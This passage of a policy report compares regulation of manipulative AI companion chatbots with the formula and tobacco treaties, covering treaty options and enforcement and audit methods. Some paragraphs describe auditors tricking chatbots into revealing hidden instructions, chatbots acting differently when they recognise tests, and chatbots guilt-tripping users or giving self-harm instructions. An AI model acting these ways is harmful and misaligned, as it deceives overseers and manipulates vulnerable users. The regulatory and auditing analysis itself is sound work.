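The coalition presented an action plan at the UN General Assembly in September. A Korean news report, *딥페이크서 아이들 지키자"⋯유엔서 '아동용 AI 출시 전 점검' 논의* (정, 2026), describes a long-term goal of requiring companies to get approval before releasing AI services that they promote as good for children. Members also want common criteria for judging AI's effects on children, and want developers to open their models to outside researchers. The approval requirement would be more demanding than anything in the Code, but a company could avoid it by not claiming that its chatbot benefits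 children.

On 10 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for a ban on AI wherever it endangers children, according to Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026). The Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), published that day, was milder. It sets out common principles and a joint commitment to independent research, with annexes on how to evaluate systems and communicate the results. The Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026), launched at the same event, deals mostly with health, hunger and conflict, and mentions unsafe digital environments as one danger among several.

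### How the conditions compare with formula and tobacco

Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not encourage a child's suicide or have sexual conversations with a minor, just as everyone agreed in 1981 that formula mixed with dirty water was dangerous. There is less agreement on emotional dependence, and hardly any on the persuasion of adults. Children's own priorities are a little different. In a consultation of more than 1,100 children in 49 countries, the most common worry was that algorithms spread fake information (68%), according to Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026).

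Campaigners have organised, but they are asking for national laws under the existing Convention on the Rights of the Child, not a new treaty. In July, more than 50 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International, signed 5Rights Foundation's joint statement, *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*. The signatories want companies to prove that systems affecting children are safe before selling them. They also want governments to ban manipulative design that exploits children or fosters dependency, and to close loopholes between jurisdictions. In their view the challenge is "no longer knowing what to do". The formula campaigners of 1979 wanted an international code and were already hurting one company's reputation with a boycott, whereas the 5Rights statement addresses its demands to governments and doesn't single out a company.

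Too many bodies could host an instrument on manipulative AI. The IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments, reports that it joined a dozen UN bodies and international organisations in signing the January statement on AI and children's rights (IPU, 2026), and six UN bodies helped to found the coalition. None has taken charge of manipulation by AI the way WHO did with formula and tobacco, and the Global Dialogue, unlike the World Health Assembly, cannot adopt rules.

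AI companies have the kind of access that formula makers had in 1979 and that WHO tried to deny tobacco companies. They belong to the coalition. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a Vatican declaration on children and AI in November 2025, published as Telefono Azzurro's *The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which the French group CeSIA said lacked teeth.

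Involving companies has some advantages, since they hold most of the evidence on how people use chatbots. But a charter they help write can make a binding rule look unnecessary, as tobacco companies hoped their 2001 standards would. The coalition could protect itself by adopting an equivalent of the tobacco treaty's Article 5.3.

### The public health case against AI companions

Some scholars want governments to regulate AI companions as they regulate medical products. Gaia Bernstein, an American law professor, makes the fullest case. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein 2026) describes three kinds of harm: missing safeguards, as when a bot encourages self-harm; addictive design, such as flattery and human-like appeals not to leave; and damage to social skills. Bernstein argues that teenagers learn social skills from disagreement and embarrassment, which an always reassuring companion spares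 them.

American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its makers intend a medical use. Bernstein wants them to consider its effect on health instead, much as the tobacco treaty looks at the "likely effect" of advertising. Companies would have to show before launch that a companion chatbot has safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Regulators could recall products already on sale, often through a remote software update, as happens with cars. Bernstein regards bills that bar minors from these chatbots as recalls, because a company could offer the product again after making it safe.

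Her best argument is that no company can safely act alone, because one that makes its AI companion less clingy loses users to rivals that do not. Nestlé faced the same problem over free hospital supplies in 1984. The argument also applies to countries, since a government may fear that strict rules at home will favour foreign companies.

The evidence for the health claim is weaker. In Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), Bernstein acknowledges that studies of harm from companion bots "are just emerging". She cites research that compares lacking social connection with smoking fifteen cigarettes a day, but this measures the danger of isolation, not whether chatbots cause it. She also cites a fall in the time Americans aged 15 to 24 spend with friends in person, from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024, but most of that fall happened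 before companion chatbots were common.

Medical approval is also slow. Bernstein puts the average at about nine years for drugs and seven for devices, whereas a company may change its chatbot several times a year. Nobody could show before launch that a companion chatbot will not displace friendships over five years. A shorter test of specific behaviour, such as how the chatbot responds when a user says goodbye, would be more practical.

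Bernstein's proposals are for the United States, but her framing of emotional dependence on chatbots as a health problem could matter more at WHO. It would bring the issue within WHO's competence, so the World Health Assembly could adopt a recommendation or even a treaty, and states would not need to found a new organisation.

### Forms an agreement could take

Most proposals for AI treaties concern a single issue, such as autonomous weapons. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by the legal researchers Villalobos and Maas, considers a framework convention for AI in general. Such a convention would leave the details to later protocols. This suits a technology whose effects are still unclear, because a detailed treaty drafted too early could fix the wrong rules for decades.

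Agreeing on a general convention first and more detailed agreements later can cause long delays. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals took effect within four months of the convention it supplements, but it is the exception among these examples. Governments may also treat a convention's vague minimum requirements as all they have to do.

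Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid treaty, with firm duties where states already agree and protocols for the rest. The treaty would list the required protocols, perhaps with deadlines. The tobacco convention was partly a hybrid, since it gave parties five years to ban advertising but left smuggling to a protocol. For manipulative AI, the firm duties would probably be telling users that they are talking to a machine and responding to suicide risk, because existing laws agree most on these. Disclosure would be the easiest duty to agree on, but it hardly weakens persuasion.

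States could instead add a protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The United States has never ratified that convention, but in 2002 it ratified two of its protocols, on children in armed conflict and on the sale of children, so this route would not necessarily exclude it. A faster option is a general comment, in which the committee of independent experts that oversees the convention explains what the convention requires. General comment No. 25 applied the convention to the digital world, including AI, in 2021. Governments do not vote on general comments, so they cannot block one, but they can ignore it.

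The times below are rough estimates based on earlier agreements.

| Form | Likely speed | Legal force | Likely parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation by WHO, like the Code | Two to seven years | None until a government passes a law | Addressed to all WHO members, so not the United States |
| Framework convention with protocols | Five to ten years, then more for each protocol | Binds states that join | Perhaps most coalition members; the United States is unlikely |
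| Protocol on children's rights | Five to ten years | Binds states that join | Many parties to the children's convention, possibly the United States |
| General comment on children's rights | Two or three years | Advisory interpretation of existing duties | Addressed to every party to the children's convention |
| UN General Assembly resolution | Months | None | Addressed to all UN members |

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China, which shows that both governments will support a general text that requires little of them. A recommendation takes longer, but it can contain detailed rules for companies, as the Code does, and national legislators can copy them. This makes it the most realistic first step for a rule that covers adults. If WHO were unwilling, UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, could add to the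 recommendation on AI ethics it adopted in 2021.

The Council of Europe's AI convention already exists, but Villalobos and Maas doubt that it can become the global treaty. Outside states need the parties' unanimous consent to join, and many took little part in drafting it. India has stayed out of the Council's earlier cybercrime convention partly because it had little part in drafting that one.

### Starting with children

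Nearly every government accepts that children need protection, and almost all are bound by the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Bernstein adds that the parts of the brain that respond to social reward mature well before those that control impulses, which makes teenagers easier to hook. Starting with children is also politically easier in the United States. The December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety, and a company that defended its right to make a twelve-year-old feel guilty for logging off would get little sympathy.

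Tobacco companies also liked youth rules, as Project Cerberus showed, because they implied that smoking was a free choice for adults. A child-only rule for AI could likewise suggest that manipulating bereaved or lonely adults is acceptable. Companies could comply by checking ages without changing the product. The rule would not cover political persuasion and paid recommendations, which mostly concern adults.

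The comparison is limited because tobacco companies proposed youth rules to avoid stricter ones, whereas the pressure to protect children from AI comes largely from campaigners and UN agencies. The tobacco precedent is still a good reason to be suspicious if AI companies begin asking for the agreement to cover only people under 18. The drafters could reduce the risk that protection stays limited to children by defining manipulative practices without reference to age, applying the strictest duties to children first, and setting a date for deciding which duties to extend to adults. Bernstein thinks recalls could also cover adults, though less fully. For example, a chatbot that encouraged suicide would be withdrawn for everyone.

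### Free speech

A chatbot's words may be protected speech, and users have an interest in hearing them. The United States made a similar objection to the infant formula Code in 1981. The objection would be stronger against a binding treaty than it was against the Code, which was a recommendation.

Bernstein replies that the rules she wants concern a product's design, which in her view includes flattery and appeals not to leave. American courts review rules less strictly when the rules do not depend on a message's content. She points out that a court declined to treat a companion chatbot's output as protected speech in the case over the Florida teenager's death. In March 2026 a jury also found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a minor through addictive design. These are trial-court decisions about young people, so they are weak evidence of how higher courts would treat a rule that protects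 adults.

The line between design and message is less clear in a chatbot than in a car, because the product consists of words. A rule against hiding a sponsor or obstructing a user who wants to leave is fairly easy to defend, but a rule against "excessive" influence on political opinion is harder to defend, and a government could use it against any chatbot that criticised the government. China's measures already combine protecting users from dependence with a duty to respect socialist values. An international text would be safer if it defined manipulation by method, such as concealment, and specified that no opinion is manipulative merely because of its content.

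Like the tobacco treaty, an AI agreement could let states apply its duties as far as their constitutions allow. More governments would then join, but some would use the exception more widely than they need to, as some have with tobacco advertising bans.

### Benefits and uncertain harm

Critics can fairly say that governments would be restricting something useful, since persuasion can correct false beliefs and companions can ease loneliness. In one study that Bernstein cites, 3% of the participating students said the Replika chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. Formula also had benefits, so the Code restricted its promotion but left it on sale. An AI agreement could similarly allow open persuasion and companions in general but prohibit particular tactics.

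Where the evidence is uncertain, the 5Rights signatories invoke the precautionary principle, under which a serious risk justifies action before proof is complete. Late rules would also hurt more users than early ones, because people become attached to AI companions. Bernstein notes that adults in relationships with companions were distressed when an update changed their companion's personality. Precaution justifies mild rules better than drastic ones. Letting someone leave a conversation costs a company little, whereas removing all companions from the market would deprive many people of something they value on evidence that is still weak.

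### Governments that want the same tools

Some governments would like to use persuasive AI on their own citizens or on other countries' voters. They would resist a ban on political manipulation and could not easily show one another that they were obeying it. An agreement limited to commercial services would avoid this problem, much as the Council of Europe's AI convention exempts national security and defence. But it would not cover covert campaigns by states, which may be the use people fear most.

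Governments have accepted marketing limits that cost them money. Japan and China both joined the tobacco treaty although both had large stakes in their cigarette industries. But Japan had worked to weaken the text, and governments that use persuasive AI would have the same incentive to weaken an agreement on it.

### The United States and China

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that domestic rules would help China win the AI race. Villalobos and Maas (2024) thought the world might end up with two regimes. The United States and its allies would form one, focused on model safety and designed to protect their lead. Countries in the global South, perhaps led by China, would form the other, focused on sharing AI's benefits. Villalobos and Maas hope that a framework convention that offers something to both sides would prevent this split.

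Rules on manipulation should be easier to separate from the rivalry between the United States and China than rules on computing power or research. A company can stop its companion chatbot from begging users to stay without making the model less capable. China has already banned several manipulative tactics at home, so it would give up little by accepting the same ban internationally. Agreement would be harder if China wanted its rules on political content included, or if Washington opposed any UN role in AI, as it opposed WHO's involvement in commercial codes in 1981.

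An agreement could begin without either country, since the tobacco treaty took effect without the United States. An American absence would matter more this time, because many of the companies concerned are American. Coalition members such as Brazil, Indonesia and Japan have many users but few of the leading developers, so they have more reason to want common rules than the countries where the companies are based.

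## How an AI instrument could be enforced, including against companies that move

If countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Japan agreed on rules for manipulative AI, they would have to enforce them mostly against companies based elsewhere. They would first have to find violations in private conversations that differ from one user to the next.

### Looking into private conversations

The cheapest method is to pose as a user. De Freitas and colleagues did this on six companion apps, opening a new account or conversation each time so that the app's memory of earlier chats could not affect the result. Only two of the apps, Chai and Flourish, had an interface that let software start new conversations automatically.

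Elsewhere, according to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), outside auditors may have to type every message by hand or test a copy of the chatbot. They make the copy by extracting the chatbot's hidden instructions, if necessary by tricking it, and giving them to a publicly available model. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give three reasons why a model may behave persuasively: it saw examples in its training text, its developer rewarded it for persuading people, or someone instructed it to. An auditor who copies only the instructions learns nothing about the rewards, so testing a copy can miss a lot.

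Company logs show what happens to real users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using software that rated them and summarised patterns without showing researchers the users' words. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to mislead or disempower them, which is another reason not to rely on complaints. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the study depended on the company's cooperation.

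A law could give regulators the right to run their own queries on the logs and receive counts and summaries. EU law does not clearly provide this right for chatbots. Goutbeek (2026) explains in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from very large platforms and search engines, and a standalone chatbot fits neither category well. The Commission may classify ChatGPT's search feature as a search engine, but that would leave out ordinary conversations.

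Users could also donate their chat histories, which can cover months of use on a real account. But people angry with a chatbot are more likely to donate than people attached to it, and someone who was manipulated may not know there is anything to report. Like IBFAN's photographs, donated chats can prove that a practice exists but not how common it is. They also contain private details about friends and relatives who never agreed to share them.

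Employees are the best source of evidence about a company's intent, because outsiders rarely know why it rewarded a model for a particular behaviour. A Nestlé executive leaked the memo about finding allies to rebut the activists, and internal files revealed Philip Morris's lobbying near Delhi. EU law protects employees who report breaches of consumer law, but leaks are too unpredictable for a regulator to plan its work around them.

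Courts can force a company to hand over its files, as they did with tobacco, but usually after people have been hurt, and a company can settle before the files become public. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, as cited by Goutbeek, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him.

### How many test conversations it takes

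Suppose a chatbot uses a banned tactic in a share *p* of its conversations. The chance that a tester sees no sign of it in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/*p* conversations, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester therefore needs about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of finding a tactic used in 1% of conversations, and about 3,000 for one used in 0.1%.

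Doctors use the same rule in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons that if they had seen no complications in *n* operations, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. De Freitas and colleagues saw no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes on Flourish, so the true rate there could be as high as 1.5%.

| What the tester is looking for | How often it occurs | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
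|---|---|---|
| Manipulative reply to a goodbye on Chai | 13.5% of goodbyes | About 20 |
| Basic income raised with a targeted user, in the eight-week experiment | 3.4% | About 90 |
| Severe potential to distort reality, on Claude | Under 0.1% | More than 3,000 |
| The rarer of two kinds of actual harm, on Claude | 0.018% | About 17,000 |

Testers need fewer conversations if they create the situation they want to check. Only 11.5% of real conversations on Flourish contained a goodbye. If goodbyes were equally rare on another app, and that app manipulated 1% of the people who said goodbye, someone reading random logs would need about 2,600 conversations for a 95% chance of finding a case, while a tester who always said goodbye would need about 300.

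One example of a violation is seldom enough for a penalty, because the company can call it a glitch. A measured rate is much harder to dismiss. If 1% of conversations broke the rules, a tester who ran 3,000 would expect to find about 30 violations and could estimate the rate at between roughly 0.6% and 1.4%.

### When a clean test is misleading

The 3/*p* rule works only if a test conversation is as likely to show the tactic as a real user's conversation, and personalisation breaks that condition. In the eight-week experiment, about 90 conversations would have exposed the hidden instructions to someone with a targeted account. If a company targeted only one user in fifty, a tester would need about 4,400 conversations, each from a different randomly chosen user. A tester using a single untargeted account would find nothing, however many conversations they had. Jones and Bergen point out that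 a chatbot can also hold back an argument until it has learned enough about someone to use it effectively, so a tester with a new account may never see it.

Some failures appear only in long conversations. Goutbeek reports that when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created accounts posing as 13-year-olds, ChatGPT explained how to self-harm within two minutes but took 65 minutes to write a detailed suicide plan. OpenAI says that its safeguards work less well in long conversations. Holding 3,000 conversations of 65 minutes would take 3,250 hours, nearly two years' work for one person. A chatbot may also be safer in English than in other languages, and the EU has 24 official languages.

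A chatbot may behave differently when it recognises a test. Test accounts tend to be new and often send tidy messages written by another model. A company could program this difference deliberately, as Volkswagen did with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. It could also arise by accident if developers correct bad behaviour in tests but miss it elsewhere. Running more test conversations would not help in either case.

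A better check is to compare tests with logs. If a tactic appears ten times as often in the logs as in the tests, the regulator learns that the chatbot uses it more with real users and that the tests are missing much of it. Regulators could also pay volunteers to use their own long-standing accounts, although a study of people with psychiatric illness may face a legal obstacle in Europe. Goutbeek notes that researchers who study a chatbot's clinical effects on patients must treat it as a medical device and get approval, even though the same patients can use it freely at home.

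### One app in three countries

Suppose a companion app's owner is registered in the Bahamas, its model runs on rented servers in Singapore, and 50,000 of its users are teenagers in Spain. The app earns €20 million a year, including €2 million from Spain, and its chatbot makes teenagers feel guilty for logging off.

Under the destination principle, the owner must follow Spanish and EU consumer law because it targets people in Spain. This determines which law applies but does not give a Spanish inspector anyone to question. The Commission's proposed enforcement reform would require companies from outside the EU to appoint a legal representative in the EU, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). An owner that already ignores the law might ignore this requirement too.

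Fines on turnover are designed for large companies. In a cross-border case under the proposal, a country need only allow fines of up to 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, which would be €80,000 here. The Commission could fine the owner up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or €1.2 million, but only for infringements with an EU-wide dimension. Current law defines these as harming consumers in at least two-thirds of member states that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If the app is popular only in Spain, Spain would handle the case. Courts also generally refuse to collect another country's fines, so the owner may never pay.

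Spain could put more pressure on the companies the app depends on:

- Apple and Google have property and staff in the EU, and can remove the app from their Spanish stores. China already makes app stores check for a safety assessment. The owner could respond by offering the chatbot on a website.
- Payment companies can refuse subscriptions from Spain. This does not affect teenagers who use a free version, and Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie all carry advertisements, so advertising networks would have to withdraw as well.
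- The company that rents out the servers can close the account if Singapore's authorities cooperate, but the owner can rent servers elsewhere.
- If the owner rents its model from a large AI developer, the developer can cut it off. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, nobody can take it back.
- Spanish internet providers can block the website. A teenager can get round the block with a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country.

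Users could also run an open-weight companion on their own computers, leaving no provider to fine. Small websites can close and reopen under a new name faster than a regulator can complete a case.

The rules would still be useful despite these gaps. An app that cannot use app stores, card payments or advertising will struggle to reach 50,000 Spanish teenagers, and most people use the services that are easiest to find. According to Goutbeek, ChatGPT has more than 100 million users in Europe. But the few people who seek out an unrestricted companion may be the most vulnerable, so the number of users covered could overstate how much the rules protect people.

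### What happened when European regulators had to share cases

Under the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main European base. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok have theirs in Ireland, and Amazon has its in Luxembourg. The law therefore made the Irish regulator responsible for many of the world's largest technology companies. The companies' locations don't show that they were looking for a lenient regulator, because most had tax and other business reasons for being there, and several had arrived before the law.

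On the day the law took effect, campaigners complained about the legal basis on which Facebook and Instagram used people's data for personalised advertising. The Irish regulator announced its decision in January 2023, more than four and a half years later, and fined Meta €390 million. The regulator had first proposed accepting Meta's main legal argument, but the other European regulators overruled it.

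Because the American company behind Replika had no European base, it had no lead regulator there and Italy could act alone. In February 2023 Italy ordered the company to stop using Italians' data, but it did not issue the €5 million fine until two years later.

Consumer law has no lead regulator, and national authorities take part in joint cases voluntarily. According to EuroCommerce's *Recommendations for the revision of the CPC Regulation* (2026), months or even years can pass between opening a joint case and checking that a company has kept its promises. Nine national authorities have never joined one because they lack the resources. When a single country acts, companies can move their business to other countries. EuroCommerce is a retail lobby whose members compete with foreign marketplaces such as Temu and Shein, so it has an interest in tough enforcement against foreign sellers.

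BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, agrees with much of this. Its position paper *Modernising Consumer Protection Enforcement in the EU* (2025) also describes traders exploiting differences between jurisdictions. BEUC says powerful companies often accept fines as a cost of doing business and may use negotiated promises to delay action. It thinks that blocking access to a service or making the company compensate consumers can be more effective.

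The Commission's reform would let it investigate the largest cases and impose fines itself. The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly in every member state, and according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the more important reason for turning the consumer directive into a regulation. EuroCommerce wants the Commission to go further and consider presuming that every national authority takes part in major cases unless its government opts out. WHO regulations have a similar opt-out.

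No world body has powers like these over companies. A global instrument should therefore not make a company's home country solely responsible for enforcement, because companies could then pick their regulator by choosing where to be based. Every country with users could keep the right to act and could use evidence that other countries had gathered. Companies would object that they might face dozens of conflicting decisions about one chatbot. Countries could partly address this by agreeing on one set of tests and leaving only the penalties to each government.

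### Inspectors and independent auditors

Afghanistan's strong formula law provided for monitors, but its committee may never have appointed any. An AI instrument could require each government to name its enforcement agency, budget and penalty procedure when it joins. Monitoring one chatbot in one language took 3,250 hours, so small countries would need a shared laboratory. The EU already has a shared online laboratory for consumer investigations.

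The harder problem is that governments might misuse this power. An inspector who can demand logs could find out who has confided in a chatbot about their politics, sexuality or illness. An instrument could limit inspectors to counts and summaries and require a court order before they see anything that identifies a user, but some governments would ignore those limits.

AI companies should not be allowed to choose their own auditors the way Nestlé did when it set up the Muskie commission. Goutbeek proposes a testing body modelled on Euro NCAP, which has published safety ratings for new cars since 1997 and is jointly run by governments, motoring organisations, consumer groups and insurers. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but when the Rover 100 got one star, sales collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. The proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star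 cars, though people who buy safer cars may also drive more carefully. A levy on AI companies could pay for a similar body, and the regulator could decide who tests which company.

The comparison with cars is limited because a car model stays largely the same after its crash test, whereas a company can change its chatbot the following week, so ratings would soon be out of date. Crash ratings also work because drivers want to survive a crash. Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer the more troubling conversations, so a low score for flattery might not put many users off. Public ratings would probably help parents and schools more than people already attached to an AI companion.

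### Keeping companies out of the decisions

An AI instrument could borrow some rules from the tobacco treaty's guidelines on industry interference, such as disclosing meetings and funding, and keeping company staff off the bodies that set policy and choose auditors. It would also need a waiting period before anyone who had worked for an AI company could audit that company.

This would deprive the auditors of expertise, since many of the people who understand these models work for the companies or used to. The best study of real logs came partly from Anthropic staff. Companies could also argue that the tobacco rules do not fit them, because most uses of a chatbot are harmless or useful and governments want the technology to improve. That is a good argument against refusing all cooperation, but it does not justify giving companies a vote on the rules. They could still supply evidence in public.

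### Definitions that can change

Because companies found ways around the wording of both the Code and the tobacco treaty, an AI instrument could require its members to review the list of banned tactics every two years. Members could also agree that changes to the list bind every member that does not object within a set period.

Lists have an advantage over general principles, which require regulators to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that this approach has not produced "spectacular results". Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, worry that rules aimed at specific harms do not address the power a company has over someone who is emotionally attached to its chatbot. They want a general duty of care, which would cover a new tactic before anyone added it to a list. An instrument could use both, with the list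 for quick cases and the general duty for the rest.

An AI instrument would also have to specify which products it covers. Goutbeek would base this on how people use a chatbot rather than how the company markets it, because many people who come to depend on one began by using it for work. Companies whose general-purpose chatbots were never meant for emotional support would then have duties too, and would have to monitor for such use to comply.

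Frequent updates would burden companies, which would have to retest their products, and governments, which would have to change their laws. A treaty body that changed the rules for whole countries would also face the objection that it was undemocratic. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a similar dispute over the Commission's proposed power to add banned designs, because EU law leaves the essential elements of legislation to the elected Parliament and the national governments. Treaty members could limit the body's power to adding examples of tactics that the treaty already prohibits in general terms.

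### Protection from trade claims

The tobacco guidelines did not count as an international standard in the plain packaging case, because they let each country design its own packet. An AI instrument would have a better chance of qualifying if it contained some uniform rules, such as a single test of how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye. Governments would have less freedom to adapt those rules, which would make negotiations harder.

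An international standard would protect AI laws from trade challenges less than it protects food laws. Chatbots are mostly services, and the WTO's agreement on services has exceptions for health and for preventing deception, but no presumption in favour of international standards as strong as the one for food laws. Other trade agreements could hinder audits. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids governments to demand a company's source code or algorithms as a condition of doing business, though they may ask for them in a specific investigation. Routine inspections might therefore be open to challenge even where investigating a complaint is not.

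The instrument could include a precedence clause, under which measures taken under the instrument prevail over the members' other trade and investment agreements. It could also deny protection to a company that re-registered in another country when a rule was already foreseeable, as Philip Morris did before suing Australia. But the precedence clause would bind only members, so the United States could still bring a trade complaint if it stayed out. Trade officials would also object that a government could use the clause to shut out foreign chatbots and protect its own. To prevent this, the clause could cover only rules that apply equally to local and foreign companies, unlike the American ban on clove cigarettes.
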